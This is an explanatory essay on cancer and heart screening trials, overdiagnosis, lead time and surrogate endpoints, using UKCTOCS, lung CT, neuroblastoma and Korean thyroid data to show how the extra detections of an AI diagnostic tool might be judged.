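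UKCTOCS, a British trial of ovarian cancer screening, has already followed women for long enough to count deaths. It randomised about 202,000 women aged 50 to 74 between 2001 and 2005. Half had no screening, a quarter had yearly ultrasound scans, and a quarter had yearly blood tests for CA-125, a protein that ovarian tumours often release. An algorithm compared each woman's CA-125 level with her earlier results rather than with a single cut-off, so a steady rise could raise an alarm even within the normal range.

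Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2021) reported the final results in *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up*. After a median of 16 years, women screened with blood tests had 39% more stage I and II cancers than unscreened women and 10% fewer stage III and IV cancers, including about 25% fewer at stage IV. But their death rate from ovarian cancer was 4% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 17% lower to 10% higher. The disease killed 296 of roughly 50,600 women in the blood-test group and 619 of 101,300 unscreened women.

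Overdiagnosis does not explain the result. Doctors diagnosed 522 cancers in the blood-test group, and an unscreened group of the same size would have had about 508, so the algorithm mostly found cancers that would have appeared anyway.

The shift may also have been too small to save many lives. Suppose that, of every 100 ovarian cancers without screening, 75 are late-stage and 25 early-stage, and that three-quarters of the late-stage patients die of the disease but only a fifth of the early-stage ones. About 61 women would die. With the trial's changes, there would be 67.5 late-stage cancers and 35 early-stage ones. If the cancers found earlier are as deadly as others at the same stage, about 58 women would die, a reduction of 6%. The trial could reliably detect only reductions of about 18% or more, so it could not have distinguished a 6% reduction from no effect.

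A third explanation is that the cancers the algorithm caught at an earlier stage were still unusually aggressive. Most ovarian cancers that doctors find early without screening are slower-growing types. A fast-growing tumour caught at stage II may already have seeded cells elsewhere, and treating it then may do little more than treating it a year later. We cannot tell from the mortality data how much of the lack of benefit is due to this and how much to the small shift in stage.

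UKCTOCS also gives a reason to be cautious about trends within a trial. In *Ovarian cancer screening and mortality in the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening*, Jacobs, Menon and colleagues (2016) estimated that blood testing had reduced deaths by 8% in the first seven years and by 23% in the next seven. Many people hoped that longer follow-up would confirm the growing benefit, but by 2021 it had almost disappeared. The reductions in stage IV cancer in NHS-Galleri also grew over time, and Rosenfeld describes further growth as an untested possibility.

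### Can late-stage cancer stand in for death?

In *Cancer Stage Compared With Mortality as End Points in Randomized Clinical Trials of Cancer Screening*, Feng, Zahed and colleagues (2024) examined whether, across 41 randomised trials, larger reductions in late-stage cancer went with larger reductions in deaths from that cancer. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two reductions rose together in an exact straight line, and 0 that they were unrelated.

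| Cancer | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ovarian | 0.99 | 0.51 to 1.00 |
| Lung | 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Breast | 0.70 | 0.26 to 0.90 |
| Colorectal | 0.39 | −0.27 to 0.80 |
| Prostate | −0.69 | −0.99 to 0.81 |

Counting late-stage cancers looks like a good substitute for counting deaths in lung screening trials. The correlation between the two is higher for ovarian cancer but comes from very few trials, and the one for prostate cancer is so uncertain that we can learn almost nothing from it. UKCTOCS is consistent with the strong ovarian correlation, because a small fall in late-stage cancer went with an even smaller fall in deaths.

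A high correlation between reductions in late-stage cancer and reductions in deaths is not enough to predict how many lives a test will save, because the same reduction in late-stage cancer can correspond to different reductions in deaths. Each 10% reduction in late-stage cancer was associated with about 7.5% fewer deaths in the lung trials, but only about 3% fewer in the breast trials.

The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* also reports that screening significantly reduced late-stage cancer in 13 trials, but 62% of these found no significant effect on deaths. Of the trials that found fewer deaths, 44% found no significant reduction in late-stage cancer. Peter Bach, chief medical officer of DELFI Diagnostics, another company that develops cancer blood tests, wrote in an accompanying editorial that using late-stage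 cancer as a substitute for deaths regularly led to the wrong conclusion.

These percentages probably exaggerate the problem. A trial may prevent deaths but record too few deaths for the difference to be statistically significant, as the ovarian example shows, and the comparison then counts it as a mismatch. The differences between cancers are a stronger objection to using the endpoint in a multi-cancer trial. Hilary Robbins, the study's senior author, points out that nobody knows how stage relates to death for most of the cancers these tests detect, because no one has screened for them before. A trial that combines all the cancers could show a large fall in late-stage disease that came mostly from cancers where earlier diagnosis does little to prevent death.

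GRAIL replied that results from single-cancer screening do not apply to its test, and that a trial lasting 10 to 20 years would evaluate an obsolete product. It proposed measuring late-stage cancer and using computer models to estimate the effect on deaths. A long trial could do harm, since people may die while a useful test waits for approval. But the proposal relies on the relationship between late-stage cancer and deaths, which Feng and colleagues found to vary. Even for late-stage cancer, the NHS-Galleri result has since differed greatly from a model's prediction.

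### Lung screening: X-rays failed and CT scans succeeded

The Mayo Lung Project is the classic example of a trial in which screening found more cancers and patients survived longer after diagnosis, but no fewer people died. It randomised about 9,200 male smokers into two groups. One group had a chest X-ray and a sputum test every four months for six years. Doctors advised the other group to have both tests once a year, and roughly half of them had X-rays.

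By 1983, doctors had found 206 lung cancers in the intensively screened group and 160 in the other. The screened group had 99 early-stage cancers compared with 51 in the other group, but the numbers of late-stage cancers were almost the same, at 107 and 109. If screening had caught dangerous tumours in time, the screened group should have had noticeably fewer late-stage cancers.

In *Lung cancer mortality in the Mayo Lung Project*, Marcus, Bergstralh and colleagues (2000) followed the men until 1996. Among those who had surgery for early-stage cancer, median survival was 16 years with intensive screening and 5 years without it. Yet 337 men in the intensively screened group had died of lung cancer, compared with 303 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but with this many deaths the trial would probably have detected a 20% reduction in lung cancer deaths if there had been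 one.

Overdiagnosis is the usual explanation for the additional cancers. If they had only been found early, the other group should have caught up once screening stopped. Instead, a later follow-up, to 1999, found that the gap had grown, with 585 cancers in the intensively screened group and 500 in the other. But overdiagnosis from screening should not keep adding cancers years after the last X-ray. The growth suggests that the intensively screened men may also have been at slightly higher risk from the start, which could have hidden a small benefit from screening.

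A much larger American trial makes a hidden benefit less likely. In *Screening by Chest Radiograph and Lung Cancer Mortality*, Oken, Hocking and colleagues (2011) compared four annual chest X-rays with usual care in about 155,000 people. After 13 years there were 1,213 lung cancer deaths with screening and 1,230 without it. Only about 5% more lung cancers were diagnosed with screening. Chest X-rays therefore seem to have failed mainly because they did not find dangerous tumours early enough. The Mayo trial's estimate of overdiagnosis may be too high.

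CT scans detect much smaller tumours than chest X-rays do. The National Lung Screening Trial randomised about 53,000 American smokers and former smokers to three annual low-dose CT scans or three annual chest X-rays. The first results, published in *Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Low-Dose Computed Tomographic Screening* (2011), showed 356 lung cancer deaths in the CT group and 443 in the X-ray group, a reduction of 20%. The death rate from all causes was almost 7% lower in the CT group.

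The CT group also had fewer late-stage cancers, with 226 at stage IV compared with 335 in the X-ray group. Stage III numbers were similar (221 and 231). So unlike Galleri, CT reduced stage IV cancers without a rise in stage III.

| | Early-stage cancers | Late-stage cancers | Deaths from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Lung Project | +94% | −2% | +13% (not significant) |
| UKCTOCS, blood tests | +39% | −10% | −4% (not significant) |
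| National Lung Screening Trial | +63% | −21% | −20% |
| NHS-Galleri | +16% | +3% | Not yet reported |

Finding more early-stage cancers was no guide to whether fewer people died. The Mayo trial had the largest increase and no benefit.

CT's success also had little to do with accuracy. About a quarter of the scans were positive, and 96% of those were false alarms, which is a positive predictive value of about 4%. Screening still saved lives because doctors could usually resolve a suspicious scan with another scan, and surgery worked for many of the tumours they confirmed.

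Longer follow-up supports this reading. *Lung Cancer Incidence and Mortality with Extended Follow-up in the National Lung Screening Trial* (2019) reports 1,701 lung cancers with CT and 1,681 with X-rays after about 11 years. The X-ray group had almost caught up, so most of the extra cancers in the CT group early on had been found sooner, and CT caused little overdiagnosis beyond any caused by X-ray screening. The CT group still had 89 fewer lung cancer deaths, but the relative reduction had shrunk to 8% because both groups kept having deaths that three scans could not have prevented.

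*Reduced Lung-Cancer Mortality with Volume CT Screening in a Randomized Trial* (De Koning, van der Aalst and colleagues, 2020) describes a second trial, in the Netherlands and Belgium, that confirmed the benefit. After ten years, there were 24% fewer lung cancer deaths among men in the CT group than among men in the group without screening.

### Prostate screening: a benefit that took decades to measure

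Screening can prevent deaths while also causing a great deal of overdiagnosis. The European prostate cancer trial began in the 1990s and offered repeated PSA blood tests to roughly half of the about 162,000 men aged 55 to 69 in its main analysis. *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening — 23-Year Follow-up* (Roobol, de Vos and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1.4% of the men invited to screening died of prostate cancer, compared with 1.6% of the others, a relative reduction of 13%.

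Screening also led to about 27 additional diagnoses for every 1,000 men invited, and prevented about 2 deaths. Most of these extra diagnoses were probably overdiagnosis, because cancers in unscreened men had had 23 years to be diagnosed without screening. A man might reasonably accept the risk of overdiagnosis for the lower risk of death, particularly now that doctors often monitor low-risk cancers instead of operating.

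Nine years into the same trial, the researchers estimated that preventing one death required inviting 1,410 men and diagnosing 48 additional cancers. After 23 years, the figures were 456 men and 12 cancers. Prostate cancer usually takes many years to kill, so the overdiagnosis appeared before the benefit. A trial of an AI that finds slow-growing disease could look like a failure after five years for the same reason.

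But a trial that has not yet shown a benefit may never show one. UKCTOCS found no significant reduction in ovarian cancer deaths after 16 years of follow-up, and the Mayo Lung Project found no significant reduction in lung cancer deaths among the men it followed for more than 20 years.

### Three times as much atrial fibrillation

In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart beat irregularly, which can let blood clots form and cause a stroke. Anticoagulants, drugs that make blood less likely to clot, prevent many of these strokes. Doctors diagnose atrial fibrillation from an electrical recording of the heart, but a short recording misses episodes that come and go.

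In *Implantable loop recorder detection of atrial fibrillation to prevent stroke*, Svendsen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021) report the LOOP trial, which tested whether continuous heart monitoring would prevent strokes. They randomised 6,004 Danes aged 70 to 90 with at least one other risk factor for stroke. A quarter received a small monitor under the skin, and doctors recommended anticoagulants if it recorded an episode of atrial fibrillation lasting six minutes or more.

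| After about five years | Monitor | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,501 | 4,503 |
| Diagnosed with atrial fibrillation | 31.8% | 12.2% |
| Started anticoagulants | 29.7% | 13.1% |
| Stroke or other arterial clot | 4.5% | 5.6% |
| Major bleeding | 4.3% | 3.5% |

Allowing for when each diagnosis happened, the monitors roughly tripled the detection rate. Strokes and other clots were 20% less common, but the confidence interval ran from 39% fewer to 5% more.

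Nobody had to judge faint images here, and the detections led to more use of anticoagulants. The most likely reason for the disappointing result is that the monitors found milder disease. Someone whose heart beats irregularly for ten minutes a month may have a much lower risk of stroke than someone whose irregular heartbeat shows up in a ten-second recording at a clinic.

A later trial, reported in *Apixaban for Stroke Prevention in Subclinical Atrial Fibrillation* (Healey and colleagues, 2023), studied about 4,000 people whose implanted devices had detected brief episodes of atrial fibrillation. About 1.2% of those given aspirin had a stroke or similar clot each year, compared with about 0.8% of those given the anticoagulant apixaban, but major bleeding was more common with apixaban. Treatment therefore reduces strokes in this milder condition, but there are fewer strokes to prevent.

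We can use these figures to estimate what LOOP should have found. The monitors led to a diagnosis in an extra 20% or so of participants. If treatment prevented about 0.46 strokes per 100 of those people each year, it would have lowered the proportion of the whole group who had a stroke over five years from 5.6% to about 5.1%, a relative reduction of 9%. A trial with LOOP's ratio of group sizes would need about 4,700 strokes to detect a reduction that small, but LOOP had 318.

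The trial was therefore too small to rule out a modest benefit, and does not prove that the monitors are useless. It does show that strokes fell far less than proportionately when detection tripled. The same question of how dangerous the extra cases are applies to an AI that finds hidden atrial fibrillation in a normal-looking heart tracing.

### An AI alert followed by fewer deaths

Lin and colleagues (2024) did measure deaths, in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*. Their AI reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the patient's risk of dying. The trial included 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan and 39 doctors. In one group, doctors received a warning when the AI classified a patient as high-risk, and in the other, patients received ordinary care without the warnings.

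Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99. Among patients with high-risk ECGs, 16% died in the alert group and 23% in the control group. If about one patient in ten was high-risk, this seven-point difference would account for the whole difference between the groups. We would expect this pattern if the alerts caused the improvement, because the AI gave doctors no warning about anyone else.

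The main change the researchers report is that high-risk patients received more intensive care. The alert warned a doctor that a patient might be in more danger than he or she appeared, but it did not name a disease or prescribe a treatment. The doctor could then examine the patient again, order tests or arrange a bed in intensive care. Cardiac deaths among high-risk patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, which explains only about two percentage points of the seven-point fall in deaths. The rest were deaths from other causes. This is plausible if the ECG reflects how ill someone is in general, but it makes it harder to tell which part of the extra care saved lives.

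Because the researchers counted deaths over the same 90 days in both groups, neither lead time nor overdiagnosis can explain the result. The size of the benefit is less certain. There were about 630 deaths, just enough to detect a reduction of 20%, and an observed reduction would have to be at least about 14% to reach statistical significance. If the true effect were 8%, any significant result would exaggerate it. Patients with alerts could also have taken intensive care beds that control patients would otherwise have had. If so, some of the gap would come from worse care in the control group, and using the alerts for everyone would save fewer lives than the trial result implies.

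Two related trials measured different outcomes, so they do not settle whether other hospitals could expect the same result. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao, Rushlow and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that gave American primary care teams an AI that looks for a weakly pumping heart. The AI raised the share of patients with a new diagnosis from 1.6% to 2.1%, but the main outcome was diagnosis, not survival. Lin's group also tested an AI that recognises heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. The median time from arrival to reopening the artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes, which should help patients, but time to treatment is also a surrogate endpoint.

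A direct repeat of the trial would give the mortality alerts to doctors at hospitals outside Taiwan and enrol enough patients to record several thousand deaths. A third group would also be useful, in which doctors received the same number of alerts, chosen by a simple score based on age, pulse and blood pressure. If patients in that group did as well as those in the AI group, the benefit would come from prompting doctors to look again, not from anything that only the AI could detect in the ECG.

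## Population records and autopsies: how much hidden disease would never have mattered

Most detection tests are never studied in a trial large enough to show whether they reduce deaths, but health services sometimes adopt them anyway. When a whole country adopts one, its cancer and death registers cover both tested and untested people. Japan tested infants for a childhood cancer, and South Korean clinics scanned the thyroid glands of healthy adults. Both efforts found many real cancers, and researchers could later use the registers to check whether fewer people had died.

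### Neuroblastoma: a cancer that looked ideal for screening

Neuroblastoma grows from nerve tissue and mostly affects small children. In about 90% of patients, it releases substances measurable in urine (Woods 2021, *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*). Doctors cure about 90% of children diagnosed before 18 months, but five-year survival is about 55% for those diagnosed between the ages of one and four (Testing Treatments, *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening*). Testing every baby's urine seemed a cheap way to catch tumours otherwise diagnosed at these later ages in time to treat them successfully.

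Screening of infants for neuroblastoma began in Kyoto in 1973. Sawada, Nakata and colleagues (1984), in *Mass screening for neuroblastoma in infants in Japan*, reported that they had tested 281,939 infants and found 16 tumours, and that 15 of the 16 children were still alive. Katanoda (2016), in *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening*, reported that survival among Kyoto's patients rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after screening began. Japan extended screening nationwide in the mid-1980s, and by 2001 about 90% of families took part.

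But some neuroblastomas shrink and disappear without treatment, and finding these raises survival even if it saves nobody.

Researchers in Quebec tested screening for neuroblastoma by offering it to every baby born in the province over five years from 1989, about 477,000 babies, and comparing them with children in parts of North America that had no screening. Woods, who led the study, reports 118 cases in Quebec, compared with an expected 54.5. Nearly all the extra cases were in infants, and cases after the first birthday did not fall. By the age of nine, 4.8 of every 100,000 Quebec children had died of neuroblastoma, compared with 3.3 to 5.3 in the comparison areas.

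German researchers suspected that six-month-old babies were too young for the test to catch the dangerous tumours, so they screened at about one year. Schilling, Spix and colleagues (2002, *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age*) offered the test in 6 of Germany's 16 states, where 1,475,773 children took it. The other states served as controls.

| Children who took the test | Cases | Deaths |
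|---|---|---|
| Cancer found by screening | 149 | 3 |
| Cancer found later, after a negative test | 55 | 14 |

Screening did not appear to reduce deaths from neuroblastoma, although a doctor judging by these patients alone might conclude that it cut the risk of death from 25% to 2%. The death rate was 1.3 per 100,000 among screened children and 1.2 in the control states. Stage 4 cancers were also about equally common, at 3.7 and 3.8 per 100,000.

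With longer follow-up, Berthold, Spix and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age*, found 13.4 cases per 100,000 births in the states that offered screening and 9.3 in the others. Woods gives the corresponding death rates as 3.5 and 3.8, a difference well within what chance could produce.

The test found tumours that would have regressed or that mild treatment would have cured anyway. Woods explains that the dangerous tumours released too little of the substances, grew too fast for a single test to catch, or resisted treatment even when small. Surgeons operated on children who did not need surgery. The National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)* lists deaths from treatment complications among the harms. It also reports a positive predictive value of 8.4% in Germany, which implies about 1,600 false alarms alongside the 149 cancers.

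### What happened when Japan stopped

The Quebec and German results appeared together in 2002. According to Katanoda, Japan's health ministry convened a committee in May 2003, and three months later the committee recommended halting the programme.

The decision went against some Japanese evidence. *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan* (Hisashige, 2014) compared 3.71 million screened children with 0.60 million who had missed the test. Neuroblastoma killed 49 of the screened children and 17 of the others, so the unscreened children died of it at about twice the rate. They also had more advanced cancers between the ages of one and four. Hisashige argues that Quebec used a less accurate urine test than Japan's later one, and that Germany's control states were poorly chosen.

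The first objection is reasonable but does not apply to Germany, which used the more accurate method. The Japanese comparison has a larger problem, because families chose whether to have their children tested. Families who skip a free test that nearly everyone accepts may also be slower to take a sick child to a doctor. At the screened children's death rate, the unscreened group would have had eight deaths, so the result depends on nine additional deaths in an unusual group of families.

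Researchers on an earlier Japanese study, which had found a 72% lower death rate among screened children, planned a good check: comparing deaths from all causes in screened and unscreened children. If unscreened children also died more often of causes that a urine test cannot affect, the families must have differed. Katanoda reports that the researchers never ran this negative control because the ministry refused access to the death certificates.

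Stopping the programme provided another test. If screening had halved the death rate among the 86% of children who took it in Hisashige's study, ending it should have raised the overall rate by about 75%. The National Cancer Institute describes a study of national records from 1993 to 2014 in which diagnoses in infants dropped sharply after the programme ended but death rates hardly changed. Ioka, Inoue and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma*, give figures for Osaka:

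| Rate per million children per year | 1975–79, before screening | 1990–94, during | 2005–09, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses under age 1 | 27.7 | 220.6 | 27.5 |
| Diagnoses at ages 1 to 4 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 26.4 |
| Deaths under age 15 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 2.7 |

Diagnoses in infants rose eightfold and then returned to their original level. After screening ended, the rate at ages one to four was higher, but deaths did not rise with it. The higher rate may include some tumours that the test would have found earlier, although the numbers are small.

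### Thyroid scans in South Korea

South Korea began a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It did not include the thyroid, a gland in the neck, but clinics already had ultrasound machines and sold thyroid scans as an extra for $30 to $50. Ahn, Kim and Welch found that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis had risen 15-fold since 1993 while the death rate stayed flat, according to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*.

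*Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2021) reports from registry data that diagnoses rose from 6.3 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 63.4 in 2012. Doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer in 128,909 people between 2011 and 2013, and 116,556 of them had surgery within four months.

About two-thirds of patients had the whole thyroid removed and needed hormone tablets for life. In insurance records for more than 15,000 operations, 11% of patients had damage to the neighbouring glands that control calcium, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. If those rates held for everyone who had surgery between 2011 and 2013, about 13,000 people had damage to the calcium-controlling glands and 2,300 had a paralysed vocal cord.

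In 2014 eight Korean doctors published an open letter blaming ultrasound screening for the epidemic. Thyroid operations fell by 35% within a year, according to Literary Hub's *How Overdiagnosing Can Go Terribly Wrong*. The letter probably helped, but Oh and colleagues found that diagnoses had begun to fall after 2012. They suggest that new guidelines on which thyroid lumps to investigate may have started the decline. By 2015 the diagnosis rate was 45% below its peak.

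Some researchers worry that doctors then became too cautious. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, found that thyroid cancer killed 0.76 of every 1,000 patients per year among those diagnosed in 2013, and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. But these rates count deaths per patient, and the later group contained fewer people with harmless tumours. If 45% of patients are no longer diagnosed and all of them had harmless disease, the death rate among the rest rises 1.8-fold with no extra deaths.

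The observed rise was about 3.6-fold, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Follow-up ended in 2019, so patients from 2018 were followed for two years at most, the period in which the most aggressive thyroid cancers kill. Patients from 2013 were also followed through several safer years, which lowered their average death rate. Counting deaths in the whole population avoids both problems, and Kim and colleagues cite studies in which these deaths kept falling into the late 2010s. That is reassuring, although a slow-growing cancer missed in 2015 might not kill anyone until much later.

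### Could better treatment have hidden a real epidemic?

A flat death rate does not prove that the extra cancers were harmless. If a disease becomes twice as common and treatment makes it half as deadly, the number of deaths stays the same. In Korea, treatment would have had to cut the risk of death by 93% to offset the 15-fold rise in thyroid cancer diagnoses, and it would have had to improve at the same pace as diagnoses rose. Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer “epidemic” in South Korea*, say there was no major improvement in treatment.

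Tumour size gives a second test, because better treatment cannot change how large a tumour is when doctors find it. Park and colleagues examined the records of 5,796 patients diagnosed in 1999, 2005 and 2008. Tumours under 20 mm accounted for 94.4% of the increase, and the median size fell from 18 mm to 8 mm. Among patients whose symptoms led to the diagnosis, tumours of 30 mm or more did not become more common.

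Cancer that had spread just outside the thyroid or to nearby lymph nodes became eight times as common. Much of this increase came from small tumours that screening had found, and cancers that had spread to distant organs hardly increased, so it is weak evidence of a real epidemic. Papillary thyroid cancer, by far the most common type, often reaches nearby lymph nodes without threatening the patient's life.

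A third test compares income groups. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that richer Koreans had more thyroid scans, more diagnoses and more surgical complications, while poorer Koreans had a higher death rate. The researchers used lung cancer and stroke as negative controls, and found that richer people had fewer cases of both and fewer deaths from them. Something other than a greater risk of disease must therefore explain why richer people had more thyroid cancer diagnoses, and the obvious candidate is that they paid for more scans.

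Better treatment improved survival in Japan. In Osaka, five-year survival among neuroblastoma patients aged 2 to 14 rose from 15.7% for those diagnosed in 1975–84 to 77.2% in 2004–07, when there was no screening. Anyone comparing death rates before and after screening began would have credited the urine test with some of this progress.

Comparing a place that screens with one that doesn't over the same period helps, because new treatments tend to reach both. In *Neuroblastoma trends in Osaka, Japan, and Great Britain 1970-1994* (2002), the death rate stayed about level in Osaka, which screened, at 3.9 and then 4.1 per million. It fell from 5.7 to 5.0 in Britain, which did not.

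Overdiagnosis and a real rise in disease can happen together, and a real rise is harder to rule out in the United States. Park and colleagues cite American research in which large thyroid tumours became more common as well as small ones. The researchers concluded that better detection could not explain the whole increase.

### What autopsies find

Ultrasound could find so many thyroid cancers because many people already had them, as pathologists know from autopsies of people who died of other causes. *Evidence categories in systematic assessment of cancer overdiagnosis* (Barchuk, Nordlund and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers had noted this reservoir of hidden thyroid tumours by 1985, long before the Korean epidemic.

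That year Harach and colleagues published a study of 101 autopsies in Finland. They cut each thyroid into slices 2 to 3 mm apart and found papillary cancer in 36% of the thyroids. Most of the tumours were less than 1 mm across, and the researchers calculated that they had missed many more of the smallest ones.

The number found depends on the slicing because a small tumour can lie between two cuts. If a round tumour has diameter $d$ and the cuts are a distance $h$ apart, the chance that at least one cut passes through it is

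$$P = \frac{d}{h} \quad \text{for } d < h$$

and a tumour wider than the gap is always cut. Suppose that, of 100 thyroids, 10 contain a 5 mm tumour and another 50 contain a 0.5 mm tumour. Cuts 10 mm apart would reveal cancer in about 8 of the thyroids, cuts 2.5 mm apart in 20, and cuts 1 mm apart in 35. Someone reading the three reports might think that the disease had more than quadrupled.

Real studies also find more cancer when pathologists examine more tissue. Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2016) pooled 35 autopsy studies and found thyroid cancer in 4.1% of people when pathologists had examined part of the gland and 11.2% when they had examined all of it. Bell and colleagues (2015) pooled 29 studies of prostate cancer and estimated that 5% of men under 30 have it, rising to 59% of men over 79.

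A more sensitive AI can find more cancers, just as a pathologist can by cutting thinner slices. If 11% of South Korea's roughly 40 million adults have thyroid cancer, that is 4.4 million people, about eleven times the number diagnosed between 1999 and 2016. An AI that improved on ultrasound would have millions more tumours to find, and a pathologist could confirm every one as a true positive.

This gives a quick check on any new detector. Suppose one scan finds cancer in a share $D$ of the people tested, and without screening only a share $L$ of them would ever have had symptoms. Even if the scan finds every one of those people, the overdiagnosed share of its detections is at least

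$$1 - \frac{L}{D}$$

If the share of people who would ever have had symptoms, $L$, is 1% and the AI finds cancer in 5%, at least 80% of its detections are overdiagnosed. Researchers can calculate this as soon as the study ends, provided that $L$ comes from a time or place without screening.

Autopsies are a limited guide to how much hidden disease would never have mattered. A tumour that pathologists find in a man who died in a car crash at 50 was harmless to him, but it might have killed him at 75. Some tumours visible under a microscope may also be too small for any scanner to detect. And hospitals now perform fewer autopsies, so much of the evidence is old.

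### Counting the excess

Autopsies measure how much disease a detector could find, and population records can measure how much of the detected disease was overdiagnosed. The usual method is to subtract the number of cancers in an unscreened group from the number in a similar screened group. The difference, called excess incidence, equals overdiagnosis only if researchers count at the right time.

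Suppose that 100 cancers a year cause symptoms in each of two groups, that every cancer is detectable for exactly four years beforehand, and that there are no harmless tumours. One group starts using a perfect test. On the first day, the test finds the 400 cancers that would have caused symptoms over the next four years. After that, it finds 100 a year, as each new cancer becomes detectable.

| Cancers diagnosed | Screened | Unscreened | Excess |
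|---|---|---|---|
| Total after 10 years | 1,400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Total after 14 years, if screening stopped at 10 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Total after 14 years, if screening continued | 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 |
| In year 14 alone, if screening continued | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Researchers who stopped counting at ten years would report 400 overdiagnosed cancers, even though none were overdiagnosed. The entire excess is due to lead time, because screening found these cancers earlier than they would otherwise have been diagnosed. The unscreened group catches up within four years if screening stops. While screening continues, the gap in total diagnoses remains, but both groups have the same number of new diagnoses each year.

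Gulati, Feuer and Etzioni (2016), in *Conditions for valid empirical estimates of cancer overdiagnosis in randomized trials*, give the general rule for trials whose control group has no screening. If the screened group stops being screened, researchers should compare total diagnoses. If it continues, they should compare diagnoses per year. In both cases they must wait until the pattern of screening has settled, and then for the longest sojourn time to pass. Waiting for the average sojourn time is not enough, because about half the cancers may take longer to surface.

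The German neuroblastoma study met these conditions unusually well because each child had only one test and the disease develops quickly. Spix, Michaelis and colleagues (2003), in *Lead-time and overdiagnosis estimation in neuroblastoma screening*, compared the extra cases at the age of screening with the drop in cases at later ages. They estimated that, per 100,000 children, the test brought forward the diagnosis of 1.0 case by about 15 months on average and overdiagnosed 6.8 cases.

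Waiting too little exaggerates overdiagnosis, but for prostate cancer the wait can exceed 15 years, and it is hard to keep a control group unscreened for that long. If the control group starts screening, overdiagnosis looks smaller than it is. Barchuk and colleagues describe a Finnish trial in which many men in the control group had PSA tests on their own initiative. The trial counted 165 extra prostate cancers per 10,000 men invited to screening, or 324 after correction for the control group's tests.

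Some researchers try to avoid the wait by subtracting an assumed lead time. Carter, Coletti and Harris, who reviewed 52 studies in *Quantifying and monitoring overdiagnosis in cancer screening*, warn that this can instead underestimate overdiagnosis. Most lead-time estimates are too long, as one of the two Slovenian estimates was, because they include overdiagnosed cancers. Subtracting them therefore also removes some of the overdiagnosis.

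### Why estimates for breast cancer disagree

Both errors have contributed to a long dispute over mammography. An analysis of Danish data by Jørgensen, Zahl and Gøtzsche estimated overdiagnosis at as much as 33%. Ciatto (2009), in *The overdiagnosis nightmare*, questioned whether the analysis had properly accounted for lead time, and considered 5% to 10% more likely. Two systematic reviews also disagreed. *Breast cancer incidence and overdiagnosis in Catalonia (Spain)* reports that one estimated 35% overdiagnosis for invasive cancers across five national programmes, while the other judged that the most reliable estimates were between −4% and 21%.

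In the United States, Bleyer and Welch estimated in 2012 that nearly a third of breast cancers were overdiagnosed. They had to guess how common the disease would have become without screening, and *Overdetection of Breast Cancer* argues that small changes in this guess can produce a very high estimate or a negative one. Suppose diagnoses rise by 35% over 30 years. If the rate would have grown by 0.25% a year without screening, about 20% of the final year's cancers are excess, but if it would have grown by 1% a year, none are.

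Researchers also divide the number of overdiagnosed cancers by different totals. Carter and colleagues accepted studies that expressed overdiagnosis as a share of the cancers found by screening, of all cancers diagnosed during the screening years, or of all cancers over a lifetime. In 2012 an independent British panel used three old trials whose control groups had not been offered screening at the end. From the same count of extra cancers, it put overdiagnosis at 11% of cancers diagnosed over the long term, or 19% of those diagnosed during the screening period.

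Two later studies used different methods. The American estimate, that 15% of screen-detected cancers were overdiagnosed, comes from a model that Ryser and colleagues (2022) fitted to the records of women who had repeated mammograms. The model allows for dormant tumours and for deaths from other causes, which avoids the early counts' error of treating lead time as overdiagnosis. But nobody can observe how a treated tumour would have behaved without treatment, and the data contained only about 700 cancers. The plausible range ran from about 9% to 27%, and Slovenia's estimate of 33%, from a similar model, is above it.

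Blyuss and colleagues (2023) compared the screening histories of English women who had breast cancer with those of women who did not. If screening only brings diagnoses forward, fewer cancers at later ages should offset the extra ones found at screening ages. They found little overdiagnosis. But women choose whether to attend, and better-off women attend more often and tend to have children later, which raises their risk of breast cancer. Without a correction, some cancers that would have occurred anyway would be wrongly attributed to screening. The researchers corrected for this, but too large a correction would hide real overdiagnosis.

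The estimates of a third or more that rest on simple counts are the weakest, because lead time and a rising background rate can both inflate them. An estimate near zero is also hard to accept, because the trials still had an excess of cancers after years of follow-up. An estimate of 10% to 20% of cancers found during the screening years fits the trials and the American model, but the trials used film mammograms from decades ago.

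None of these figures applies to an AI's extra detections. Researchers could estimate how many of those detections would never have mattered by comparing a region that adopts AI with a similar neighbour that waits long enough before doing so, provided that the adopting region's cancer registry records which cancers only the AI had flagged.

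## Software flaws: a field where a detection can be proved by demonstration

When an AI flags a tumour that no radiologist can see, it may take years to learn whether the tumour was there. Claims about software are often much quicker to check. If an AI reports a flaw in a program, a programmer can run the program on the input that supposedly breaks it. If the program fails as the report describes, the flaw is real, whatever experts believed beforehand.

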